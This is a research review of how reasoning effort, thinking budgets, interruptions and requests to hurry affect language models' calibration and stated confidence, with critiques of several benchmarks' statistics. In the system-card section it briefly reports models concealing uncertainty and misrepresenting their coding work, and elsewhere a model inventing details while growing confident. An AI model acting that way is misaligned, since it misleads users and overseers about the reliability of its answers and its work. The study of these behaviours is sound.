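A well-calibrated model's 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. If coverage is 65%, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, and the shortfall of 25 percentage points is equivalent to the overconfidence gap.

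A model could get perfect coverage by making every interval enormous. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, therefore also use an interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width:

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbb{1}[y < l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbb{1}[y > u]$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the penalty for a miss is twenty times its distance from the interval. The score uses the logarithms of all the values, which keeps questions with large numbers from dominating the average.

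One question asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. An interval from 100 to 150 million ounces would contain that value and score 0.41. A much narrower interval, from 120 to 130, would just miss it and score 0.48.

The benchmark has 1,000 forecasting questions made from news articles, with outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. To keep models from knowing the answers, Qin and Andriushchenko used only models with an earlier knowledge cutoff. For the comparison of effort settings, they gave each model the question and some background, but no search tool, and asked for a 90% interval. Coverage is before the slash and the interval score after it:

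| Effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% / 7.43 | 65.4% / 7.45 | 69.9% / 8.35 | 63.1% / 8.62 |
| Medium | 78.4% / 6.97 | 69.7% / 7.05 | 71.4% / 8.12 | not available |
| High | 76.0% / 7.42 | 72.6% / 6.74 | 72.7% / 7.80 | 65.0% / 8.29 |

Both measures improved with effort in the two Claude models and in Gemini. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort and about equally well at low and high. Opus 4.5 gained the most, 7 points of coverage, but its coverage at high effort was still 17 points below 90%.

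Opus's gain is the only one clearly larger than sampling noise. If each figure is based on about 1,000 answers, a coverage of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, and the other models' coverage changed by less than that. All the settings used the same questions, so a paired comparison might reveal smaller differences. The sample can't be exactly 1,000 answers, because Opus's coverage at low effort was 65.36% before rounding, which would be 653.6 answers.

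The improvement in the interval score doesn't by itself show that the intervals became narrower, although Qin and Andriushchenko describe it as better sharpness, which normally means narrower intervals. An interval whose upper end was 1,100 times its lower end would score about 7 from width alone, so misses must account for most of these scores. The models may have made their intervals wider at high effort, or placed them better, or both.

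Whether the request specified a confidence level mattered about as much as effort. When Qin and Andriushchenko gave GPT-5.4 a search tool and asked for 90% intervals, 75% of its intervals contained the true value, compared with 68% when they didn't specify a level. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 74% and 67%. A model has no target to meet when the level is unspecified, but someone who just asks for "a range" will tend to get one too narrow to rely on.

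### A study that found no overall benefit

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, reached a less favourable conclusion about effort. They asked models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, or the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The 400 questions drew equally on data about personality, US health, global health, and jobs and salaries. They calculated the answers from the underlying data so that a model couldn't recall a published figure.

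Nine reasoning models gave an estimate and a 95% interval at up to three effort levels. For every combination of model and effort level, between 9% and 44% of the intervals contained the true value. Two models without reasoning, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, were similarly overconfident.

Hobor and colleagues then pooled the reasoning models and tested whether the results differed between effort levels. Neither coverage (p = 0.25) nor the likelihood of the true value under the model's estimate (p = 0.22) changed significantly, but the intervals became wider relative to the estimates (p = 0.001). According to Hobor and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, OpenEstimate, gave similar results, with effort making little difference to the estimates of six leading models.

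Missing answers bias the pooled tests. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner had a budget of 2,000 tokens and often used it all on reasoning, returning nothing. It gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions at this setting, and Gemini 3 Pro gave none to 21.5%. Both models gave valid answers to every question at high effort. Hobor and colleagues note that the answered questions tended to be the easier ones.

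DeepSeek left some of the harder questions unanswered at low effort, which makes low effort look better than it was. Its median error was only 5.9% at that setting, compared with 24.2% at high effort, when it answered everything. The missing answers may also explain part of the increase in interval width, since the harder questions answered only at higher effort probably needed wider intervals. Comparing only the questions that a model answered at every effort level would remove this bias.

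Most of the invalid answers were requests for clarification or more information, which Hobor and colleagues consider appropriate when a model's confidence is low. An empty reply from a model that has run out of tokens doesn't express uncertainty in this way. Coverage leaves out both kinds of answer, so an experiment on reduced reasoning should count them separately.

### Why the two studies differ

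Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro appear in both studies, so the models don't obviously explain the different results. Opus provides the cleanest comparison because it failed to answer fewer than 2% of Hobor and colleagues' questions at any setting. More reasoning barely reduced its median error on population statistics, which was 23.6% at low effort and 22.9% at high effort, but its coverage on the forecasting questions rose by 7 points.

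The tasks probably account for much of this difference. A model making a forecast can reason from the background to recent trends, consider what might change, and widen its interval accordingly. To estimate how many Germans score very high on a personality trait, a model mostly needs to know something about the data, which reasoning can't supply. The results for GPQA and SimpleQA differ in a similar way.

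The studies differ on which models benefit from more effort. On population statistics, all three OpenAI models became more accurate, with GPT-5.2's median error falling from 70.6% at low effort to 37.3% at high effort, but the Claude models did not. On forecasts, both Claude models improved and GPT-5.1 did not. A company therefore can't assume that a model whose estimates improve with effort on one task will also improve on another.

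The statistics also conflict less than the conclusions do. Judging by the rates of invalid answers, the pooled tests included about 8,700 valid answers. Tests of that size could easily miss a change of two or three points in coverage, and the gains for Sonnet and Gemini on *QuantSightBench* were no bigger. Pooling also mixes models that improved with models that didn't. Hobor and colleagues' result is good evidence against a large general benefit from higher effort on this task, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

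Effort mattered less than the choice of model. On population statistics, Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the effort setting made a much smaller difference than that in both studies.

Recalibration also helped more than effort did. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, starting with questions whose answers were known. They measured how far each true value lay from the model's estimate, in units of the width of the model's interval. They then chose a multiple of the width large enough for 95% of the intervals on those questions to contain the true value, and applied the same multiple to new questions. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases.

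The multiple was typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues' formula extends the new interval by that multiple of the original width on each side of the estimate, so the new intervals are four to ten times as wide as the old ones. The paper describes them as two to five times wider. Many would be too wide to be useful, but that width is appropriate when a model has little information about the quantity.

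The correction was fitted separately for each model, dataset and effort level, so the results don't show whether a correction fitted at high effort would still work at low effort.

### Models released in the second half of 2026

A search in December 2026 found no calibration results by effort setting for any model released since July. The experiments above that varied effort all used models from 2025. Developers do test newer models at different settings, and some publish the results in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany a release. In OpenAI's recent cards, the measures closest to confidence concern factual errors and misleading statements.

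OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. For its section on hallucinations, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Neither measures the model's confidence. In a separate simulation of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5, but this comparison was between models, not between effort settings.

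OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, with a particularly large improvement at very low reasoning settings. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at maximum effort. These tasks test whether a model truthfully reports what it did, which is different from whether it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

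If Astra stated the same confidence as earlier models, making fewer errors at low settings would make it less overconfident. But its confidence may also have risen, as o3-mini's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did on GPQA when they became more accurate. The remaining errors could also be harder to detect. We can't distinguish these possibilities from error rates, so the 2025 results are weak evidence about how far to trust a current model's confidence at low effort.

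## Two studies that found more overconfidence with longer reasoning

Higher effort settings improved calibration on some tasks and did little on others. Two papers, however, conclude that longer reasoning makes language models overconfident. If that were generally true, cutting reasoning would both save money and make confidence reports more reliable.

### Guessing how certain climate scientists are

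*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who write these reports give many of their statements a confidence level, based on the evidence and on how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues hid the level and asked each model to choose among "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". The 300 test statements (50 low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high) came from a dataset they had introduced in *ClimateX* (2023).

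The model therefore guesses how certain experts are about a statement, not how likely its own answer is to be right. Suppose a model answers "high" for a statement that the scientists labelled "medium", and adds that it is only 40% sure of this guess. Lacombe and colleagues would count the answer as overconfident because "high" is above "medium". But if the guesses it is 40% sure of are right 40% of the time, its confidence in its own answers is calibrated. The researchers never asked models how sure they were of their guesses, so "overestimation" is a better name for what they measured.

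They scored the levels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average guess with the average label, which is 1.5. Their percentages seem to be relative to the average label, so an overestimate of 20% would be about 0.3 of a level.

The main experiment varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking and peaked at 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and recovered slowly above 8,192, returning to 41.7% at the largest budget. Overestimation rose from 6% without thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens.

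### What 300 statements can show

With 300 statements, an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 4 points if the errors are independent. The early gain of 3.3 points (ten statements) and the 6-point drop from no thinking to 768 tokens (1.5 standard errors) are both well within noise. The 9.3-point drop from the peak to the low point is about 2.3 standard errors, but comparing the best and worst of many budgets tends to produce large differences by chance. Gemini was given the same statements at every budget, so a paired comparison, which counts how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, might detect smaller changes.

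The increase in overestimation is better supported. It is about 0.23 of a level, or roughly three standard errors even if Gemini's guesses varied as much as the scientists' labels. A second dataset also supports it. Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini to classify 1,053 chemicals and other exposures by how confident the International Agency for Research on Cancer is that they cause cancer. Overestimation rose from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4%, a little over two standard errors, as soon as thinking was turned on. However, one of the agency's five groups is "not classifiable", which does not fit neatly on a confidence scale.

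Thinking probably made Gemini 2.5 Flash overstate how certain the experts were, which matters to someone who asks a model how settled a scientific question is. But the abstract's claim that larger thinking budgets "consistently" impair calibration is too strong, because most of the change came in the first few hundred tokens and accuracy on the climate statements recovered at the largest budgets.

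Too little reasoning could also explain the low point at 768 tokens. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that Gemini 2.5 often can't finish its reasoning on a low budget. Its accuracy on the obscure facts in SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points when the budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Unfinished reasoning would explain why accuracy on the climate statements recovered at a much larger budget, which is hard to explain by too much reasoning. It wouldn't explain the peak at 64 to 192 tokens, but that peak may be noise.

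### Search and the printed labels

When Lacombe and colleagues let the models search the web, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 45.0% to 88.3% for Flash. They conclude that access to evidence limits performance on this task more than reasoning does.

The models may have found the answers online. The IPCC prints each label in brackets directly after its statement, in reports that anyone can download, and the dataset's creators collected the labels by searching for those brackets. A web search for the statement can return the label with it, so the model doesn't have to weigh any evidence. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documented this problem on medical benchmarks. After a research agent retrieved a page containing the question and its answer, its accuracy was usually above 95%.

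Hobor and colleagues ran a small test of search on population statistics that nobody had published in the form they asked for. Search made the estimates worse overall and increased Gemini 3 Pro's median error by 77%. The task was different, but the result suggests that the gain from search on climate statements depended heavily on the label being online.

Even without search, some models may have reproduced labels memorized in training. In *ClimateX*, GPT-3.5's guesses followed the scientists' labels about twice as closely for the IPCC volume published before its knowledge cutoff as for the two published afterwards. The volumes cover different subjects, so this isn't conclusive. But to the extent that the task tests memory, longer reasoning can't improve the answers much.

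### The early-commitment explanation

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, by Prakul Hiremath and Harshit Hiremath, proposes a mechanism by which reasoning could produce overconfidence:

1. The model settles on a hypothesis in the first few tokens of its reasoning.
2. It generates the rest of the trace with that hypothesis in view, so most of what it writes supports the hypothesis.
3. It reads the whole trace when it states its confidence, and a more consistent trace leads to a higher figure.

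In this model, accuracy depends only on the first step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions on which the first hypothesis is wrong, and $\bar{c}(B)$ the mean confidence with a reasoning budget of $B$ tokens. The overconfidence gap is then

$$\text{gap}(B) = \bar{c}(B) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

If a model commits early to its first hypothesis, longer reasoning raises its mean confidence $\bar{c}(B)$ but doesn't change its error rate $\varepsilon$. If the first hypothesis is wrong on 30% of questions, accuracy stays at 70%, and a rise in mean confidence from 70% to 95% widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from zero to 25 points. If confidence had started at 50%, the first 20 points of the rise would have improved calibration, and the model would have become overconfident only after confidence passed 70%.

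Hiremath and Hiremath assume that support for the hypothesis never becomes less likely as the trace grows, and that confidence increases with the share of supporting tokens. Their conclusion that confidence rises follows almost immediately from these assumptions. They acknowledge that real models can reverse a conclusion partway through a trace, so how often this happens is an empirical question.

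Early errors strongly influence the final answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took nearly complete correct solutions, changed the answer in each by 1 or 10, and gave them to two reasoning models as the first step of their traces. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation and from 71.4% to 37.0% in Qwen3-8B. The models still recovered from about a third of the planted errors. An error inserted into a nearly complete solution may also mislead a model more than one it makes itself.

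Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured persistence more directly. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions without reasoning and then again with full reasoning. Among the questions it first got wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro (exam questions), 36% on DetectBench (finding clues in a text) and 62% on MuSR (reasoning about stories). The model therefore often kept a wrong answer, but on two of the three benchmarks it usually changed its answer.

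Shen and Yao also showed Qwen3-8B two of its own answers, one from partway through its reasoning and one from the end, without saying which was which. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 0% of the time on MuSR and 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro. The token probability of its wrong choices averaged 100%. This is good evidence that a model can be very sure of a mistake it reached by reasoning. However, the reasoning here replaced a right answer, whereas in the early-commitment model it keeps a wrong one in place.

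The timing doesn't fit the early-commitment model very well either. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and checked which answer the model would give. The probability of the final answer usually jumped in a single step, on average around the middle of the trace, and later sentences barely changed it. Before the jump, models often gave other answers with some confidence, then dropped them. The researchers kept only traces in which reasoning had helped, so they can't say how often a first error survives. But their result suggests that models commit once, suddenly, after some exploration, whereas in the early-commitment model confidence builds up token by token.

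*The Cost of Reasoning* found that token probabilities rose as a trace converged on an answer, but longer traces had lower confidence on average. Reaching a conclusion seems to raise confidence more than length does.

Zhao and colleagues measured where gpt-oss-20b's final answer first appeared in its reasoning trace when it got SimpleQA questions wrong. At high effort, the answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens as at low effort. Because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, this was only 17.2% of the way through the trace, compared with 45.7% at low effort. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that the model committed to its answer earlier.

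### Forty-seven trap questions

Hiremath and Hiremath tested their idea on 47 questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but a careless calculation gives 10. The researchers ran each question three times at each budget and then asked for a confidence between 0 and 1.

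The reasoning budgets were nominally 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, but they were set only through the prompt and not enforced. The light prompt asked for two or three sentences of reasoning, the medium one for a step-by-step solution, and the heavy one for several approaches and a check of the work. Because the heavy prompt also asked for a different kind of reasoning, any benefit might come from the checking rather than the length.

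Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model from 2024, has results at all four budgets. Mean confidence in this table is the sum of the published accuracy and gap:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
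| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The paper's title says that reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence", and Hiremath and Hiremath's theory predicts that expected calibration error (ECE) first falls and then rises as the budget grows. The published ECE instead rises from no reasoning to light reasoning, then falls to its lowest value with heavy reasoning. In their results section, they say that the figures don't match the predicted curve, but call them "partial" support because the worst ECE comes at an intermediate budget.

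They also warn about missing data. Only 574 of 1,368 calls (42%) produced a valid answer to a trap question, and a model that is unsure may be more likely to hedge than to give a number. But fewer answers may be missing than those figures suggest. The 1,368 calls would fit 57 questions, made up of the 47 traps and ten others, each asked three times at four budgets in two models. The second model, Llama-3.3-70B, has results only without reasoning, which leaves five conditions with results. Those would contain 705 answers to trap questions if none were missing, and 574 is 81% of that. The share of missing answers could still differ between budgets, and the paper doesn't give it for each one.

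### Why the published ECE can't be right

ECE can't be smaller than the size of the overconfidence gap, because both add up the same weighted differences between confidence and accuracy, but ECE drops their signs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Bigr| = |\text{gap}|$$

This holds for any choice of bins. It also holds for averages over several runs, because it holds in each run.

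Every row of the table breaks this rule. Without reasoning, the gap is 0.493 but the published ECE is 0.044. The single result for the 70B model also breaks it, with a gap of 0.155 and an ECE of 0.035. Either the ECE figures are wrong, or they were calculated from a different set of answers than the gaps. A coding error could explain the mismatch. Many answers had a stated confidence of exactly 1, and if the software left that value out of the top bin, it would have excluded the most overconfident answers.

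If the accuracies and gaps are right, they determine the real ECE quite closely. ECE exceeds the gap only when some bins are underconfident, and a model with a mean confidence of 98% can have very little underconfidence. The ECE must have been between 0.49 and 0.59 without reasoning, 0.25 and 0.29 with light reasoning, 0.34 and 0.36 with medium, and 0.24 and 0.28 with heavy. Calibration was therefore worst without reasoning, by a wide margin.

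Llama reported almost complete confidence in its answers at every reasoning budget, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy mostly depended on accuracy. From no reasoning to heavy reasoning, confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28. The accuracy gain is nearly three standard errors, even if each of the 47 questions counts only once. The 8-point drop in accuracy from light to medium reasoning is less than one standard error, so the data don't establish that calibration got worse at any step.

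### Whether cutting the reasoning would help

Going from heavy reasoning to none would double Llama-3.1-8B's overconfidence gap on trap questions. Turning thinking off reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's overestimation of the experts' certainty, but we can't infer from this how it would affect the model's confidence in its own answers.

Questions about obscure facts provide better evidence that reasoning can do harm. Mei and colleagues found that ECE rose with reasoning effort on SimpleQA, and Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect without asking for a confidence figure. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", so the decision to answer was a rough confidence report. On SimpleQA, going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers by about 25 percentage points. At low effort, it had declined to answer 95% of the questions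 that it newly got wrong at high effort. In one trace, "maybe in 2005" turned into "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with invented details in between.

Comparisons between models can't settle how often overconfidence grows with longer reasoning. On *KalshiBench*, a set of 300 forecasting questions introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), GPT-5.2 at its highest effort had the worst expected calibration error of the models tested (0.395, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5), but the paper didn't compare this result with GPT-5.2 at lower effort. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports the opposite association on tasks with several correct solutions, where longer traces went with more moderate confidence, but task difficulty could affect both trace length and confidence.

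Even on obscure facts, the effect of longer reasoning depends on the model. When Zhao and colleagues extended the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from about 530 tokens to 1,580, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by more than 12 percentage points, mostly because it declined to answer more questions. Less reasoning would have caused more confident errors in this model, although it would have prevented many in gpt-oss-20b.

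## Interruptions and requests to answer faster

A budget or an effort setting limits reasoning before it starts, but a user who runs out of time can also stop a model while it is working or ask it to hurry. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, scoring correctness and length but not confidence. Their results still bear on confidence because models often don't respond to a time limit as intended. A model may keep reasoning after a forced stop, or stop reasoning when asked only to speed up.

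### Two kinds of time limit

The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and the programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The main models were Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b at high effort and Magistral Small. Wu and colleagues let each model finish its reasoning, then cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its full length and continued from there in one of three ways:

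- A hard stop. The software closed the reasoning block, and the model wrote its reply freely.
- A hard stop with a forced answer. The software also began the answer, by opening a box for a mathematical result or a block of code.
- A request to hurry. The software left the reasoning block open and added a passage in the model's own voice, saying that the user wanted an answer soon and that it would "deliver the solution without delay".

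After a plain hard stop, accuracy generally rose with the share of the reasoning trace that the model had completed. According to the project page for UC Berkeley's *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, even a stop halfway through reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy dropped sharply when models were forced to answer, so some of the apparent robustness to early stopping came from reasoning they did after the stop.

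The effect also depended on difficulty. Wu and colleagues grouped the AIME problems by the length of the full trace and found that hard stops did most of their harm on problems with mid-length traces. They made almost no difference to the problems with the shortest traces, and did little harm on those with the longest, which the models mostly got wrong anyway.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped Qwen3-14B after a set number of tokens and measured its accuracy. Unless the model had already finished, they took the option letter with the highest probability as its answer, so it could not continue reasoning in the answer. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, 76.6% at 8,192 and 76.8% with the full trace.

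### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Wu and colleagues call reasoning that continues after a hard stop "reasoning leakage". When the stop came 30% of the way through, leakage made answers up to ten times longer. Forcing the answer to begin didn't always prevent it, because a model can reason in the comments of a program. In one example, the model interrupts its code with dozens of comments, including "So I'm stuck again", about when a road is essential to the shortest route.

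How often reasoning leaks into the final answer depends on the model. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, an audit of methods for ending reasoning early, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) searched final answers for thinking markers and words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". They found signs of continued reasoning in nearly 50% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early stops, about 20% of Gemma 4 E4B's, and almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. But Wu and colleagues found leakage in gpt-oss-20b when they looked at answer length. A word search misses reasoning that contains none of the chosen words, so the near-zero rate may partly reflect that model's style.

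Non-thinking modes have a similar problem, because a model can still write at length with thinking turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem with thinking off and had an accuracy of 24%. With thinking on, it averaged 11,394 tokens and had an accuracy of 63%. The non-thinking answers were, on average, nearly four times as long as the median reasoning trace (1,083 tokens) that Qwen3-14B wrote on MMLU-Pro in one of Carlon and colleagues' experiments.

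Training can make this worse. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), much of the accuracy that reinforcement learning adds in non-thinking mode comes from thinking that leaks into the answers. The paper cites a model trained without a length limit whose non-thinking responses were nearly as long as its thinking ones.

A confidence report that looks reliable at a nominal budget of zero may therefore follow thousands of tokens of reasoning, which is why an experiment needs to count every token the model generates. Some of the earlier experiments are safer from this problem than others:

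- Podolak and Verma's model generated only about 15 tokens per question at a budget of zero, so its poor confidence reports really did come without reasoning.
- Yoon and colleagues added "Answer:" after each cut, which left less room for further work than a plain hard stop.
- Their comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off is less clear, because they asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes. It may understate the difference that reasoning makes.
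- In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B became more confident during training in non-thinking mode. If its answers also came to contain more reasoning, that may have contributed.

Leakage can also cause a confidence figure to be matched with the wrong answer. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, Chris is 4, Ben is "two times older" than Chris, and Caroline is "three times older" than Ben. After a hard stop, Qwen3-1.7B gave Caroline's age as 12, then wrote out an explanation and arrived at 24, the intended answer. Software that recorded the first answer and a confidence figure stated at the end would pair 12 with the model's confidence in 24.

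### Abandoned reasoning after a request to hurry

On easier problems, a request to hurry usually shortened the output without much loss of accuracy. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, it sometimes led a model to end its reasoning almost at once and give a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and identify it by whether the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context window. On a sample of 50 cases, this rule agreed with human judgement 90% of the time.

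The rates for gpt-oss-20b depended on when the request arrived:

| Share of the trace completed | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

When the request to answer faster came at the 30% point, panic caused over 90% of the new errors. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on the harder tasks. Panic was more frequent in gpt-oss-120b than in the smaller gpt-oss-20b (52.8% against 30.7%). Magistral's output length barely changed after the request.

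The wording of the request may have contributed. The added passage appears in the model's own reasoning as a promise to finish promptly, so a model that continues the text consistently will tend to stop soon. A user message that only mentioned a deadline might have a weaker effect.

Asking for speed at the start seems less harmful than asking later. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to questions from three datasets, and the models gave shorter responses while largely keeping their accuracy. Carlon and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B at 512 tokens and found that telling it in advance to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%, partly because it finished more often before the stop. These questions were mostly easier than AIME's, so the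 timing of the request may not be the only reason the results differ.

Stating a specific token limit had much less effect. Carlon and colleagues also prompted the model to reason concisely within a stated number of tokens. Raising that number from 512 to 16,384 lengthened the median reasoning trace on graduate-level science questions only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. The limit evidently worked only as a general request for brevity, so there is little reason to expect the model's confidence to reflect how tight the limit is.

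### A hurried answer and an unfinished trace

When a model is asked to answer faster, it still writes the end of its reasoning trace, whereas a hard stop cuts the trace off. The hurried trace may look complete even when the answer is wrong.

One of Wu and colleagues' examples concerns a lottery in which 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and one wins the grand prize. Someone who has won a prize therefore has a 1/115 chance of having won the grand prize. gpt-oss-20b had already worked out the 115 and was checking it when the request to hurry arrived. It wrote "We have all the elements needed for the final answer", set out a tidy solution with headings, and then incorrectly simplified the last fraction to 1/105. A model that judged its confidence from this text would find few signs of doubt.

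Carlon and colleagues provide some evidence that models make confident mistakes more often when they finish reasoning than when they are cut off. They let gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then cut a high-effort trace for the same question at the same length. The finished traces led to the right answer 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more often. But the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 20.9% to 36.0% of the finished traces, depending on the model, benchmark and effort setting, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the cut traces.

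Carlon and colleagues used two scores that treat confident mistakes differently. Log loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the correct option. It is 1.4 for an even guess among four options and 9.2 when $q$ is 1 in 10,000, and it has no upper limit. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one answer. The finished traces did worse on log loss in all eight comparisons, but better on the Brier score in seven of the eight. Stopping early by choice therefore gave more right answers, but confidence in the wrong ones was almost total.

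These are token probabilities, so stated confidence may behave differently. The comparison also involves effort settings, not requests to hurry. Still, a shortened trace that reaches a conclusion is more like a finished trace than like one cut off mid-calculation, so its mistakes could easily come with high stated confidence too.

The mention of time might still lower stated confidence. Software can also count the tokens between the request and the end of the reasoning, and send answers to a reviewer when the model stopped almost immediately. This check doesn't depend on the model's confidence report.

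Stopping early may also make a model less confident in its right answers. Nguyen and colleagues had another model score how well the remaining reasoning supported each answer. In 63 of 64 comparisons, correct answers had weaker support after early stopping than with full reasoning. If a model bases its confidence on its own trace, as Podolak and Verma suspect, weaker support could lower its confidence. Support often fell further for wrong answers, so the model might still be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. But the scoring model had access to reference information, so its scores can't be treated as the answering model's confidence.

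### No direct evidence on stated confidence under a deadline

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have recorded a model's stated confidence under a deadline, a latency limit or an instruction to be quick. Wu and colleagues warn that interrupted models sometimes give wrong answers "with high confidence", but they didn't measure this. Other studies of time pressure have measured different outcomes. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), for example, found that telling models to respond quickly changed how Gemini Pro and Claude 3 judged whether someone had broken a rule, but had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2.

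Among experiments that measured stated confidence, Hiremath and Hiremath's is probably the closest to testing interruptions or requests to answer faster. But their prompts asked for brevity without mentioning time, and Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence was near the maximum at every reasoning length.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens of reasoning traces and asked models how confident they were in the partial solutions. On average, models reported higher confidence in the same traces when the prompt contained additional context. A message about time also changes the context, so it could affect stated confidence even if the reasoning stayed the same.

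*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that mean stated confidence hardly changed as prompts raised the penalty for wrong answers. The paper treats this stability as desirable, which is reasonable because a larger penalty doesn't make a given answer less likely to be correct. A deadline, however, can make the answer worse. If stated confidence is just as stable when a user asks the model to hurry, the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy will grow by the full drop in accuracy.

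## Truncated context and missing evidence

Shortening a document can remove the answer, which a deadline does not do. To test whether models become less confident or decline to answer when evidence is missing, researchers have shortened passages, removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, asked questions that have no answer, and given clues one at a time.

### How much uncertainty missing text should add

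Statisticians often deal with gaps in data by multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in 1987. Suppose some people in a health survey didn't report their weight. Filling every gap with an average would make the population look less varied than it is, and the researcher would misjudge how many people are obese. Multiple imputation fills the gaps with plausible values drawn at random, does this $m$ times, and analyses each completed dataset separately. The total uncertainty of the final estimate is

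$$T = \bar{U} + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)B$$

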